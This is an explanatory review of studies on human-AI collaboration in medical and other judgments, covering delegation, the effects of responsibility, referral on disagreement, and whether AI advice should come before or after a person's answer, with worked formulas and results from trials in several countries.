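Feedback on whether an AI was right may help people delegate well only if they also see how certain the AI is before they decide. In *Enhancing AI Use*, participants chose whether to delegate images to an AI. Some saw the AI's certainty before deciding, some saw afterwards whether it had been right, and others saw both or neither. Across 56,000 decisions, people delegated 19.5% of images with neither kind of information, 25.0% with certainty alone, 17.5% with outcomes alone and 29.2% with both. Seeing outcomes alone also made them worse at choosing which images to delegate, while seeing both made them better. The benefit of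 combining the two was clear only in the second half of the experiment, so *Enhancing AI Use* suggests that people need time to learn how the AI behaves.

*Knowing (Not) to Know* (von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which domain experts made predictions and could delegate each one to an AI. Experts who first saw how the AI generally reached its predictions became better at judging their own ability, and they delegated more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when the AI's logic differed from their own, which made them less overconfident.

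More information isn't always better, though. In *Believing vs. Achieving*, Spitzer and Holstein (2026) asked 240 people to classify other people's incomes or delegate the task to an AI. Without extra information, participants rated the AI about 10 points higher on individual cases than they had rated it in general. Charts of its accuracy for different kinds of people removed most of that gap, but the gap returned when participants also saw charts of the income data. Spitzer and Holstein call the gap "AI optimism", although the AI was right 77% of the time, so the higher ratings weren't obviously too high. Participants' ratings had a larger effect on how much they delegated than on the team's accuracy. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also found that people delegated more when they believed the AI was more accurate.

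Experienced people did better in a trivia tournament that Gor, Sung and colleagues organized for 23 skilled players and 16 AI systems (*AI, Take the Wheel*, 2026). On some questions, an AI teammate could answer without asking anyone. A wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question, so teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have with their AIs always on, and that muting captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, and most came too late. These players had an easier judgment to make than the people with the photographs, because they watched an AI play and then decided whether to keep it for the rest of the game, rather than deciding again for each question.

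An organization can also assign whole kinds of task in advance. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, model a choice between *automation*, where the AI works alone, and *augmentation*, where it advises a person. When they applied the model to image classification with limited staff time, the best plan automated the easier tasks and used AI advice where people and the AI performed similarly. People handled the hardest tasks without AI. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta show that automation is more accurate than augmentation when

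```
odds that the AI is right         share of wrong advice that people ignore
-----------------------------  >  ----------------------------------------
odds that the person is right     share of right advice that people ignore
```

The top share on the right covers people who would have been right alone, and the bottom share covers those who would have been wrong. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 80%. Their odds of being right are then 9 and 4, so the left side is 2.25. If people ignore 60% of the wrong advice and 20% of the right advice, the right side is 3, and augmentation is better, with 91.2% accuracy. If they ignore only 40% of the wrong advice, the right side falls to 2 and the AI should work alone.

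### Does it matter who is responsible?

People may weigh an AI's answer differently if they will be blamed for a mistake. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and analyzed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases. For each, they gave a first diagnosis, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning, and could revise their own diagnosis if the two differed.

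Three of the groups first read a statement about how physicians and the AI's developers would share responsibility. In the "dynamic" version, reminders of responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
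| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.04 |

The dynamic group led the group without a statement by 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 4 to 21 points). The lower accuracy under equal sharing could be due to chance, but those physicians' confidence clearly matched their accuracy less well. Making physicians fully responsible had no clear effect on either measure.

The equal and dynamic groups revised their diagnoses at similar rates, and more often than the other two groups. Since all the groups' first diagnoses were about equally accurate, the dynamic group must have made better revisions. Liu and Wu suggest that physicians who share responsibility equally may become less careful, but they didn't measure how responsible anyone felt. The trial was also small, the physicians knew what they had been told about responsibility, and no real patients were at risk. Reminders may lose their effect in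 a clinic where they appear every day.

### Referral on disagreement

In Liu and Wu's trial, the physician who disagreed with the AI also settled the disagreement. The hybrid confirmation tree gives that job to a second person. Berger and colleagues derive its accuracy by adding up the ways it can reach the right answer. Let h be each person's chance of being right and m the AI's, and assume that all three judge independently:

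```
first person and AI both right                       h × m
first person right, AI wrong, second person right    h × (1 − m) × h
first person wrong, AI right, second person right    (1 − h) × m × h

accuracy                   =  hm + h²(1 − m) + h(1 − h)m
human judgments per case   =  1 + h(1 − m) + (1 − h)m
```

If each person and the AI are right 80% of the time, accuracy is 0.64 + 0.128 + 0.128, or 89.6%. The first person judges every case, and the second judges only the 32% on which the first person and the AI disagree, for an average of 1.32 human judgments per case. A majority vote of three people is also 89.6% accurate, but it takes an average of 2.32 human judgments per case even if the third person votes only when the first two disagree.

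When the AI and the people differ in accuracy, subtracting the majority vote's accuracy from the tree's gives

```
difference  =  2h(1 − h)(m − h)
```

The tree replaces one person's vote with the AI's. That vote matters only when the two remaining people disagree, which happens in 2h(1 − h) of cases. In those cases, the AI's accuracy exceeds that of the person it replaced by m − h. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, the tree is 0.32 × 0.10, or 3.2 percentage points, more accurate than the majority vote.

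The tree differs from the AI alone only when both people would disagree with the AI. It beats the AI if two people who agree are more likely to be right than the AI is:

```
h² / (h² + (1 − h)²)  >  m
```

For people who are right 80% of the time, the left side is 94.1%. If the AI is more accurate than that, letting two people overrule it loses more correct answers than it gains.

### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

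The tree can't correct a mistake that the first person and the AI share, because the second person never sees the case. To study this, Berger and colleagues use a model in which the AI and the second person sometimes copy the first person's answer and otherwise judge independently. They measure the overlap with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 if two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Their formulas give these results when everyone is 80% accurate:

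| Kappa, person and AI | Kappa, person and person | Shared mistakes accepted by the tree | Tree's accuracy | Majority vote's accuracy | Human judgments (tree / majority) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4% of cases | 89.6% | 89.6% | 1.32 / 2.32 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 12% | 84.8% | 89.6% | 1.16 / 2.32 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4% | 84.8% | 82.4% | 1.32 / 2.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12% | 82.4% | 82.4% | 1.16 / 2.16 |

In the second row, the person and the AI make the same mistake three times as often as in the first. The tree therefore needs fewer human judgments, and a manager who looked only at workload would think it had improved. In the third row, the people tend to make the same mistakes as each other. The second person is right on only 65% of the disputed cases, but the majority vote's accuracy falls even more. When all members are equally accurate, the tree beats the majority vote if people's answers overlap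 less with the AI's than with one another's.

The overlap also grows if the first person sees the AI's answer before judging, since some of the agreement will then be imitation.

People, too, treat agreement as a sign that an answer is right. In another part of the trivia tournament, teams answered first and then saw answers from two AI teammates. Teams that started with a wrong answer rarely failed to adopt a correct one from an AI. But Gor and colleagues report that when one AI repeated the team's mistake, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

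### Six tests on real judgments

Berger and colleagues simulated the tree using existing answers from people and AI models in six datasets:

| Task | People | AI | Tree's gain over three-person majority (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermoscope | 157 dermatologists | Image classifier | 10.4 |
| Skin cancer, other photographs | 145 dermatologists | Same classifier | 8.5 |
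| Deepfake videos | 132 online participants | Winner of a detection contest | 7.9 |
| Criminal rearrest within two years | 400 online participants | Simple formula using age and past crimes | 2.3 |
| World events, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 111 online participants | Statistical forecasting model | 10.4 |
| World events, ForecastBench | 500 online participants | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5 |

The tree used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than the majority vote. It also beat majority votes of up to 15 people. In five of the datasets, people's answers overlapped more with one another's than with the AI's, which favors the tree. The exception was the rearrest dataset, where the tree's gain was smallest.

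The AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets, even on rearrest, where it was only slightly better than people. Berger and colleagues' formulas predict this result when given the observed accuracies and overlaps. On accuracy alone, an organization with any of these AIs should have let it decide.

They argue for the tree in situations where law, ethics or public trust rules that out. At least one person supports every final decision, but when the first person and the AI agree, nobody has examined the AI's reasoning. The tree also made fewer errors than the average person working alone, though some cases needed a second opinion. The simulations reused old answers, so no second person knew they were breaking a tie.

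An organization can adjust the tree by changing how readily the AI reports a positive result. For the skin images, if the AI labels every image "melanoma", the final answer is "melanoma" whenever either dermatologist chooses it, and if the AI never uses that label, both dermatologists have to choose it. Between these extremes, an AI that reports melanoma more readily leads to fewer missed cancers but more false alarms. In every dataset, at least one setting did better than the majority vote on both kinds of error.

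### Comparing the three triggers

Model confidence, a person's choice and disagreement each need different information and let different errors through:

| Trigger for referral | Information needed on each case | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low model confidence | A confidence score that reflects how often the AI is right | Mistakes the AI makes with high confidence |
| A person's choice | The person's sense of their own accuracy, and ideally of the AI's | Mistakes the person feels sure about, and the AI's mistakes on delegated cases |
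| Disagreement | Separate answers from a person and the AI | Mistakes they share |

Routing cases by the AI's confidence can save the most human work, because nobody has to look at the cases the AI keeps. It worked well with the photographs, where the classifier's average confidence of 76.9% almost exactly matched its accuracy. The confidence scores were much less useful in the trivia tournament, where different developers had built the AIs. When players relied on the scores to choose an answer, they were right only 52.3% of the time. A learned deferral rule can correct for misleading scores, but it needs past cases with known answers.

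Letting a person choose requires no record of past cases, but someone has to look at every case long enough to decide whether to keep it. If they misjudge their own ability, that time may add little, as happened with the photographs.

Referring cases on disagreement doesn't require good confidence scores or good self-knowledge, but it does require a person to judge every case in full. It can catch a mistake that the AI makes with complete confidence, as long as the first person gets the case right. A confidence rule can catch some mistakes that disagreement misses, because the AI may be unsure of a wrong answer that the first person shares. An organization could therefore send a case to the second person if either trigger applies, though this would mean more referrals.

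Even perfect detection of shared mistakes would leave many errors. In the example where everyone is independent and 80% accurate, the tree gets 104 of every 1,000 cases wrong, and 40 of these are shared mistakes. In the other 64, the workflow correctly sends the case to a second person, who chooses the wrong answer.

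## Should the AI give its opinion before or after the person?

A radiologist who sees the AI's result along with the scan may find a small bleed sooner, or consider a diagnosis they would not have thought of alone. If the result appears only after the radiologist has written down an answer, the hospital gets two separate judgments and a record of what the radiologist would have reported alone, which it needs to find out whether the AI helps. In most experiments so far, AI-first workflows were at least as accurate as person-first ones. But the differences were often small, and the results conflict on which order makes people follow the AI more.

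### Anchoring

*Anchoring* is the influence of a first opinion on a later judgment. In an AI-first workflow, the anchor is the AI's opinion, and a radiologist who has read "no fracture" may search the image less carefully. Asking the person for a provisional answer first makes that answer the anchor instead, and someone who has already written "no fracture" may defend it against a correct alert from the AI.

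Many researchers measure how much advice changes people's answers with a design called the judge-advisor system. As *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes it, a person gives an initial answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. When the answers are numbers, the *weight of advice* is the change from the first answer to the final one, divided by the difference between the first answer and the advice. If a pathologist's first estimate is 20%, the AI's is 40% and the pathologist's final estimate is 30%, the weight is 0.5.

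In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51, and the AI's influence appeared stronger under time pressure. The paper calls this anchoring on the AI's advice, but a weight of 0.5 would be ideal if the pathologist and the AI were equally accurate and made unrelated errors. The weight can't be calculated for people who see the AI's opinion from the start, because it requires an answer given beforehand. To compare the two orders, researchers have to look at how often the final answers match the AI's and what happens when the AI is wrong.

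### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also misjudge how much new information an opinion contains. *Correlation neglect* means treating two overlapping opinions as separate evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter with an example. A disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. With only one opinion, a positive flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient based on independent evidence, the chance is 83.1%.

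Now suppose the AI relies on the same X-ray shadow as the doctor and always agrees. The second flag adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who treats the flags as independent evidence will believe it is 83%.

Amin and colleagues turn this into a general model. The person and the AI each average some clues from a common pool to estimate an unknown quantity. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the AI uses 30 clues and the person knows 20 of them, λ is 2/3. The model measures accuracy by *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of the errors. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows at the outset, τH that of the person's clues and τA that of the AI's. The expected squared errors are

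```
person alone                             1 / (τ₀ + τH)
AI alone                                 1 / (τ₀ + τA)
person with AI, ignoring the overlap     1/T + 2λτA/T²,   where T = τ₀ + τH + τA
```

The term 1/T is the error they would have if they shared no clues, and the second term is the cost of the overlap. With λ = 2/3 and both τ₀ and τH equal to 1, the formulas give these results:

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, ignoring the overlap | Person with AI, allowing for it |
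|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

A weak AI makes this person slightly worse, even though a third of its clues are new. When the AI is as good as the person, the two together do better than either alone. A stronger AI's advice still helps the person, but the AI would do better alone. Someone who allowed for the overlap correctly would have the lowest error in every row.

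The main result is that whether advice helps depends on the overlap as well as on how good the AI is. If the person has less than half of the AI's clues, advice always helps. If the person has more than half, advice helps only when the AI's precision exceeds (τ₀ + τH)(2λ − 1), which is 2/3 in the example. When the overlap is above 1/2 + τH/(2(τ₀ + τH)), which is 3/4 in the example, the team is never the best choice, so the better of the two should work alone.

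Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, it will eventually do better alone than with a person, unless people learn to use its advice better. Their conclusion assumes that the AI has enough clues. If much of what a doctor knows comes from examining the patient, and the AI doesn't have those findings, the AI may run out of new clues before it overtakes the doctor.

The model doesn't account for order. It assumes that the AI's opinion doesn't change the person's clues, so it covers double counting but not anchoring. Order can still affect the overlap, because an AI that reads the person's answer before giving its own may repeat part of it, and the person may then mistake the repetition for confirmation. When an office averages independent figures one after another, changing the weights can undo the effect of the order, but it can't recover a finding that someone never looked for.

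### X-rays, knee scans and heart traces

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image. The other eight gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's results and could then revise it. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those that scored at least 60%. A finding counted as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had identified it.

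| | AI-first | Person-first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that the radiologists also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

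"Clearer findings" are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least. Giving a provisional answer first made radiologists less likely to agree with the AI on these findings, whether or not it was right. The AI-first group was two percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and four points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, AI-first is more accurate overall if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. This AI was right on 94% of all findings. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because only 7% of the findings were present and a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%.

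The strongest evidence of anchoring comes from findings near the 60% line. Scores of 59% and 61% reflect almost the same evidence, but the AI flags only the second. The AI-first group reported 20% of the findings just below the line and 48% of those just above it, while the person-first group reported 25% and 40%. Most of the difference between the groups came from findings that don't need immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, the AI-first group reported it 76% of the time and the person-first group 65%. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%.

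The person-first radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so giving a provisional answer first did not obviously slow radiologists down, but individual speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a slowdown. Seeing the AI's advice first sometimes made radiologists more cautious. When they saw a finding that the AI had not flagged, the AI-first group wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for the person-first group.

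*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) found a larger advantage for giving the AI's opinion first. In one experiment, 12 radiologists read 240 knee MRI scans, half in each order. In the other, 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), 23 of them in the AI-first group and 21 in the person-first group. Both experiments used a simulated AI, which was right on 80% of the knee scans and 70% of the ECGs. For half of the knee scans in each order, the radiologists also saw a map of the regions that had most influenced the AI's answer.

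| Readers | Alone | Person-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans without maps, less specialized radiologists | 77% | 84% | 81% |
| Knee scans without maps, more specialized radiologists | 81% | 85% | 85% |
| Knee scans with maps, less specialized radiologists | 77% | 73% | 83% |
| Knee scans with maps, more specialized radiologists | 81% | 80% | 86% |
| Heart traces, novices | 45% | 63% | 83% |
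| Heart traces, experts | 66% | 68% | 82% |

AI-first was more accurate overall in both experiments. For the knee scans, however, the whole advantage came from the cases with maps, and person-first did at least as well without them. In the person-first workflow, the maps made radiologists more likely to accept the AI's answer even when it was wrong. The knee-scan experiment was too small to establish differences between individual conditions, but we can't attribute its overall result to order alone.

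The heart traces are harder to explain. AI-first readers were right more than 80% of the time, while the AI was right only 70% of the time and unaided experts 66%, so these readers can't simply have copied the AI's answers. Cabitza and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who commit to an answer defend it, while people who start from someone else's suggestion examine it more critically. The AI-first group never gave unaided answers, so a difference in skill between the two groups could also explain some of the gap.

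Despite these results, Cabitza and colleagues recommend person-first workflows when a hospital introduces an AI system, and at regular intervals afterward. Staff members' initial answers would show whether they were losing skills and how often the AI changed their decisions.

### Diagnosis with language models

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested both orders with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians could read the AI's analysis before forming their own. In the person-first group, 43 physicians answered using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then had to keep or revise their answers. In both groups, the AI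 could also summarize where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% | not reported separately |
| AI-first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Person-first | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | |

Both orders clearly did better than ordinary resources. The three-point difference between them could be due to chance (95% confidence interval, −1.7 to 7.6 points), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. AI-first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps. The time difference could also be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant after Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions.

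The physicians in the person-first group were much more willing to reconsider than the veterinary radiologists were. Their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis. The trial had no group that worked without AI throughout, and the score for ordinary resources comes from the person-first group's first answers.

The physician's answers could also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues checked 58 sampled cases to see whether the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of the person-first cases and 3% of the AI-first cases. Recommended next steps overlapped completely in 52% and 24%, respectively. The researchers had told the AI to analyze each case independently, but in the person-first cases its input included the physician's answers. A physician who treats the AI's agreement as independent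 support makes the mistake that Amin and colleagues describe. A hospital could avoid this by running the AI on the case alone and hiding the result until the physician has answered.

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested PULSE, a language model that also searches the medical literature, on 82 difficult hormone-disorder cases. PULSE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 57.3% of cases, compared with 34.6% for junior specialists and 23.4% for residents working alone. In *serial* (person-first) use, five junior specialists diagnosed the cases, then diagnosed them again after seeing PULSE's output. In *concurrent* (AI-first) use, three other junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start.

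| | Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | Correlation with PULSE |
|---|---|---|
| Serial, junior specialists | 47.6% to 56.1% | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| Concurrent, junior specialists | 45.1% to 59.8% | 0.29 to 0.60 |
| Concurrent, residents | 48.8% to 62.2% | 0.39 to 0.75 |

Accuracy was similar in the two workflows, but the physicians who saw PULSE's output last (the serial group) followed it more closely. The opposite happened with the dog X-rays. None of the serial specialists did better than PULSE alone, while at least one specialist and one resident in the concurrent group did. Those who departed from PULSE more also made more mistakes that PULSE had not made. There were few physicians, and each group had different ones, so individual habits could explain much of the difference.

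### Why the results differ

The best order depends largely on how good the AI is compared with the people using it. An order that moves people toward the AI's answers will help if the AI is usually right when they disagree. In the experiment with dog X-rays, the AI outperformed the aided radiologists, so even indiscriminate anchoring brought a small gain. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which teams beat their better member by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were more accurate than the AI, and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. Teams lose accuracy when people overrule a better AI too often or follow a worse one too often.

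Less experienced people may gain more from seeing the AI's opinion early. On the heart traces, novices who saw the AI's opinion first scored 38 points higher than unaided novices, and experts who saw it first scored 16 points higher than unaided experts. When people gave their own opinion first, the gains were 18 points for novices and 2 for experts. PULSE's residents also did well in concurrent use, but no residents tried serial use, so we can't tell whether the order was responsible. Everett and colleagues, however, found that years of experience made no significant difference.

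Recording a provisional answer doesn't always make people stubborn. Specialists in PULSE's serial workflow corrected 35% to 47% of their initial mistakes. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, people who had already made a forecast gave a single piece of advice an estimated weight of 0.55 to 0.65. What people have to do after recording an answer may matter more. The veterinary radiologists could glance at the AI's results and move on, and changing an answer meant reopening a list of 33 findings, whereas the specialists using PULSE had to make a new diagnosis. In *More Isn't Always Better*, participants had to pick out the features that the AI's explanation had highlighted before answering again.

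Finally, "person-first" covers two different workflows. In the experiment with dog X-rays, the AI worked only from the image, but in the trial by Everett and colleagues it also had the physician's answers. If the AI hasn't seen the person's answer, its agreement is separate evidence, at least to the extent that the two don't make the same mistakes. If it has, some of its agreement comes from repeating that answer.

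### Withholding the AI's opinion

A hospital can avoid anchoring on the AI altogether by never showing its opinion to the people who judge the case. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, in *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025), call this *displacement*. It works like the hybrid confirmation tree, and the second person sees neither of the earlier answers. The researchers simulated it with existing answers from four medical experiments:

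| Task | People alone | AI alone | AI-first | Person-first | AI withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 84% | 77% | 87% |
| Heart traces | 54% | 70% | 82% | 66% | 63% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | not tested | 88% | 89% |
| Endoscopy videos | 77% | 82% | not tested | 80% | 85% |

Withholding the AI's opinion was the most accurate option in three of the four tasks, although its lead over person-first on the spinal X-rays could be due to chance. The knee scans and heart traces overlap with the 2023 experiments, so their AI-first results are not a second confirmation.

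The paper's formulas show when withholding should work. For withholding, the formula is the hybrid confirmation tree's, in which h is a person's chance of being right and m the AI's. For person-first, the second person's accuracy on disputed cases is replaced by r, the chance that a person who disagrees with the AI ends up with the right answer:

```
person-first:   hm + [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)m] × r
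```

The two workflows differ only when the first person and the AI disagree. Withholding the AI's answer is better if a colleague judging the case afresh is more likely to be right than the first person choosing between their own answer and the AI's. When people and the AI are each right 80% of the time, the tree, which sends disagreements to a colleague, is 89.6% accurate. If the first person settles the disagreements instead and gets 60% of them right, accuracy falls to 83.2%.

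Berger and colleagues similarly conclude that advice underperforms because people don't distinguish well enough between right and wrong advice and, on the whole, rely on it too little. When two people judge separately, neither has to decide whether the other's advice is right or how much to rely on it.

The formulas are only a rough guide. Cabitza and colleagues used them, with estimates of how well people had relied on the AI, to identify the most accurate workflow in each of the four tasks. But with the same estimates, the person-first formula gives an accuracy of about 78% for heart traces, where the observed figure was 66%, and about 77% for spinal X-rays, where it was 88%.

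Withholding the AI's opinion also protects skills in principle, because staff have to keep making judgments without help. Cabitza and colleagues rate AI-first workflows as carrying a greater risk of dependence than person-first ones, which involve more interaction with the AI than displacement does. These ratings are the researchers' own assessments, not measurements of skill. But a first reader who never finds out that the AI disagreed can't learn from the disagreement. The paper suggests a variation in which the first reader later receives the second reader's findings.

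By the paper's count, AI-first takes one human judgment per case and person-first takes two. Withholding would take an average of 1.32 on the knee scans, where people and the AI agreed 68% of the time. The count probably overstates the work in person-first, because confirming an earlier answer can take seconds, while a second reader has to start from the beginning.

### Placing the AI according to risk

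The best time to use the AI may also depend on the patient. Dai and Singh, in *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion*, compare using AI as a gatekeeper, which screens patients to determine who needs a specialist, with using it as a second opinion after the specialist's evaluation. As Afroogh and colleagues summarize the results, a gatekeeper suits low-risk patients because it prevents unnecessary treatment, and a second opinion suits high-risk patients because it catches missed diagnoses. For some patients at intermediate risk, where uncertainty is greatest, it was better not to use the AI.

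An AI gatekeeper goes further than the AI-first workflows in the experiments, because a patient it turns away may never reach a specialist. Wrongly turning patients away matters least where disease is rare, which fits the recommendation for low-risk patients. The result for intermediate risk is more surprising, because people might most want another opinion in doubtful cases. Afroogh and colleagues extend the idea of risk-dependent roles to other fields, but they also argue that there is no justification for people to work entirely without AI, which is hard to reconcile with the result they cite.

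The dog X-ray study gives some support to treating cases differently. The order made a clear difference to findings that could wait and almost none to critical ones, so a clinic might show the AI's results early for the less urgent findings without much effect on how its staff judge the critical ones. But Fogliato and colleagues divided the findings this way only after seeing their main results, so another experiment would have to confirm the pattern.

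### What would make the studies comparable

A direct test would randomly assign people to judge the same cases unaided, AI-first, person-first or with the AI's opinion withheld. Each person would first judge a separate set of cases alone, so researchers could check whether the groups were equally skilled. The heart-trace experiment had no such check for its AI-first readers.

The researchers would also need to generate the AI's output once for each case, before anyone had answered, and show everyone the same version. This would prevent the echo that Everett and colleagues found, and it would stop the AI from giving different physicians different diagnoses for the same case, as it could in their trial. Explanations would have to be the same in both orders, and people in the person-first group would have to explicitly confirm or change each answer.

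In some studies that appear to compare work with and without AI, people using the AI can also see their own earlier answers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms alone, then rated the same ones with AI four weeks later. The gap was meant to reduce the influence of memory, but the residents could see their first ratings during the second session. The paper therefore describes the results as reassessment, not independent reading with AI. The study belongs with the person-first experiments and can't show how the residents would have read a new mammogram with the AI's result beside it.

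Results would be easier to apply elsewhere if researchers reported accuracy separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong, as Fogliato and colleagues did for the clearer findings. A hospital with a different AI could then estimate which order would suit it, using the calculation behind the two-thirds break-even point. To measure the effect on skills, researchers would have to test the same people without AI, both before they started using it and after several months of use.

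## How do workflows with junior staff, senior staff and AI perform?

There is very little direct evidence. The closest to a direct test is a field study in Nigeria in which a health worker, a language model and a physician assessed the same patients, always in that order. Most related studies leave out one of the three roles, or reconstruct the workflow afterwards from answers that people gave alone. None of these studies randomly assigned cases to different orders of the three, so they don't show which of Ferrario's two trees for an expert, an assistant and an AI works better in practice. They are more useful on the narrower questions of whether an AI improves the junior person's work and whether the senior person corrects the remaining errors.

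### Does the AI improve the junior person's plan?

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) followed 660 patient visits at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health extension worker, who has a three-year diploma, examined the patient and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then examined the patient from scratch and provided the treatment. Afterwards, the physician graded both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which.

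Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of visits they reported that the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the model's advice lowered that figure by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The share of plans that left out a needed drug fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but the revised plans included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

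The advice was part of the problem. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and those about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's as toward it. Health workers followed roughly a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at picking the ones that brought them closer to the physician's plan. The model also received only the health worker's notes, so it lacked any symptom the health worker had missed. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap.

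The results also depended on who graded the plans. Academic physicians reviewed the written notes of 59 selected patients and found errors in the revised plans 16 percentage points less often than in the originals. The physicians who had met the same patients saw a difference of only 3.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure. The academics may have known more about its long-term risks, or the physicians in the clinic may have had a better idea of which patients would keep up the treatment.

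This is a reason to be cautious about a larger, more encouraging study from Kenya, which relied on written notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. AI Consult uses the language model GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes as they work. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for advice they can ignore, and a red alert that they have to acknowledge before continuing.

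Penda randomly gave half its clinicians access to AI Consult. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and independent physicians graded the notes from 5,666 of them. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. Treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it, and diagnostic errors in about 29% and 35%. Two physicians grading the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

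The study mainly compared work with and without an AI, but Penda also changed the process along the way. It had first considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back, so Penda moved the check to when a clinician finished each part of the notes. In the first month, visits with the tool ended with an unresolved red alert almost as often as visits without it, in which clinicians weren't shown the alerts. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its staff and showed each clinician how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with the tool that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group without it.

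The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that the coaching mattered. But Penda did not randomly assign the coaching, several things changed at once, and the margins of error for the two periods overlap.

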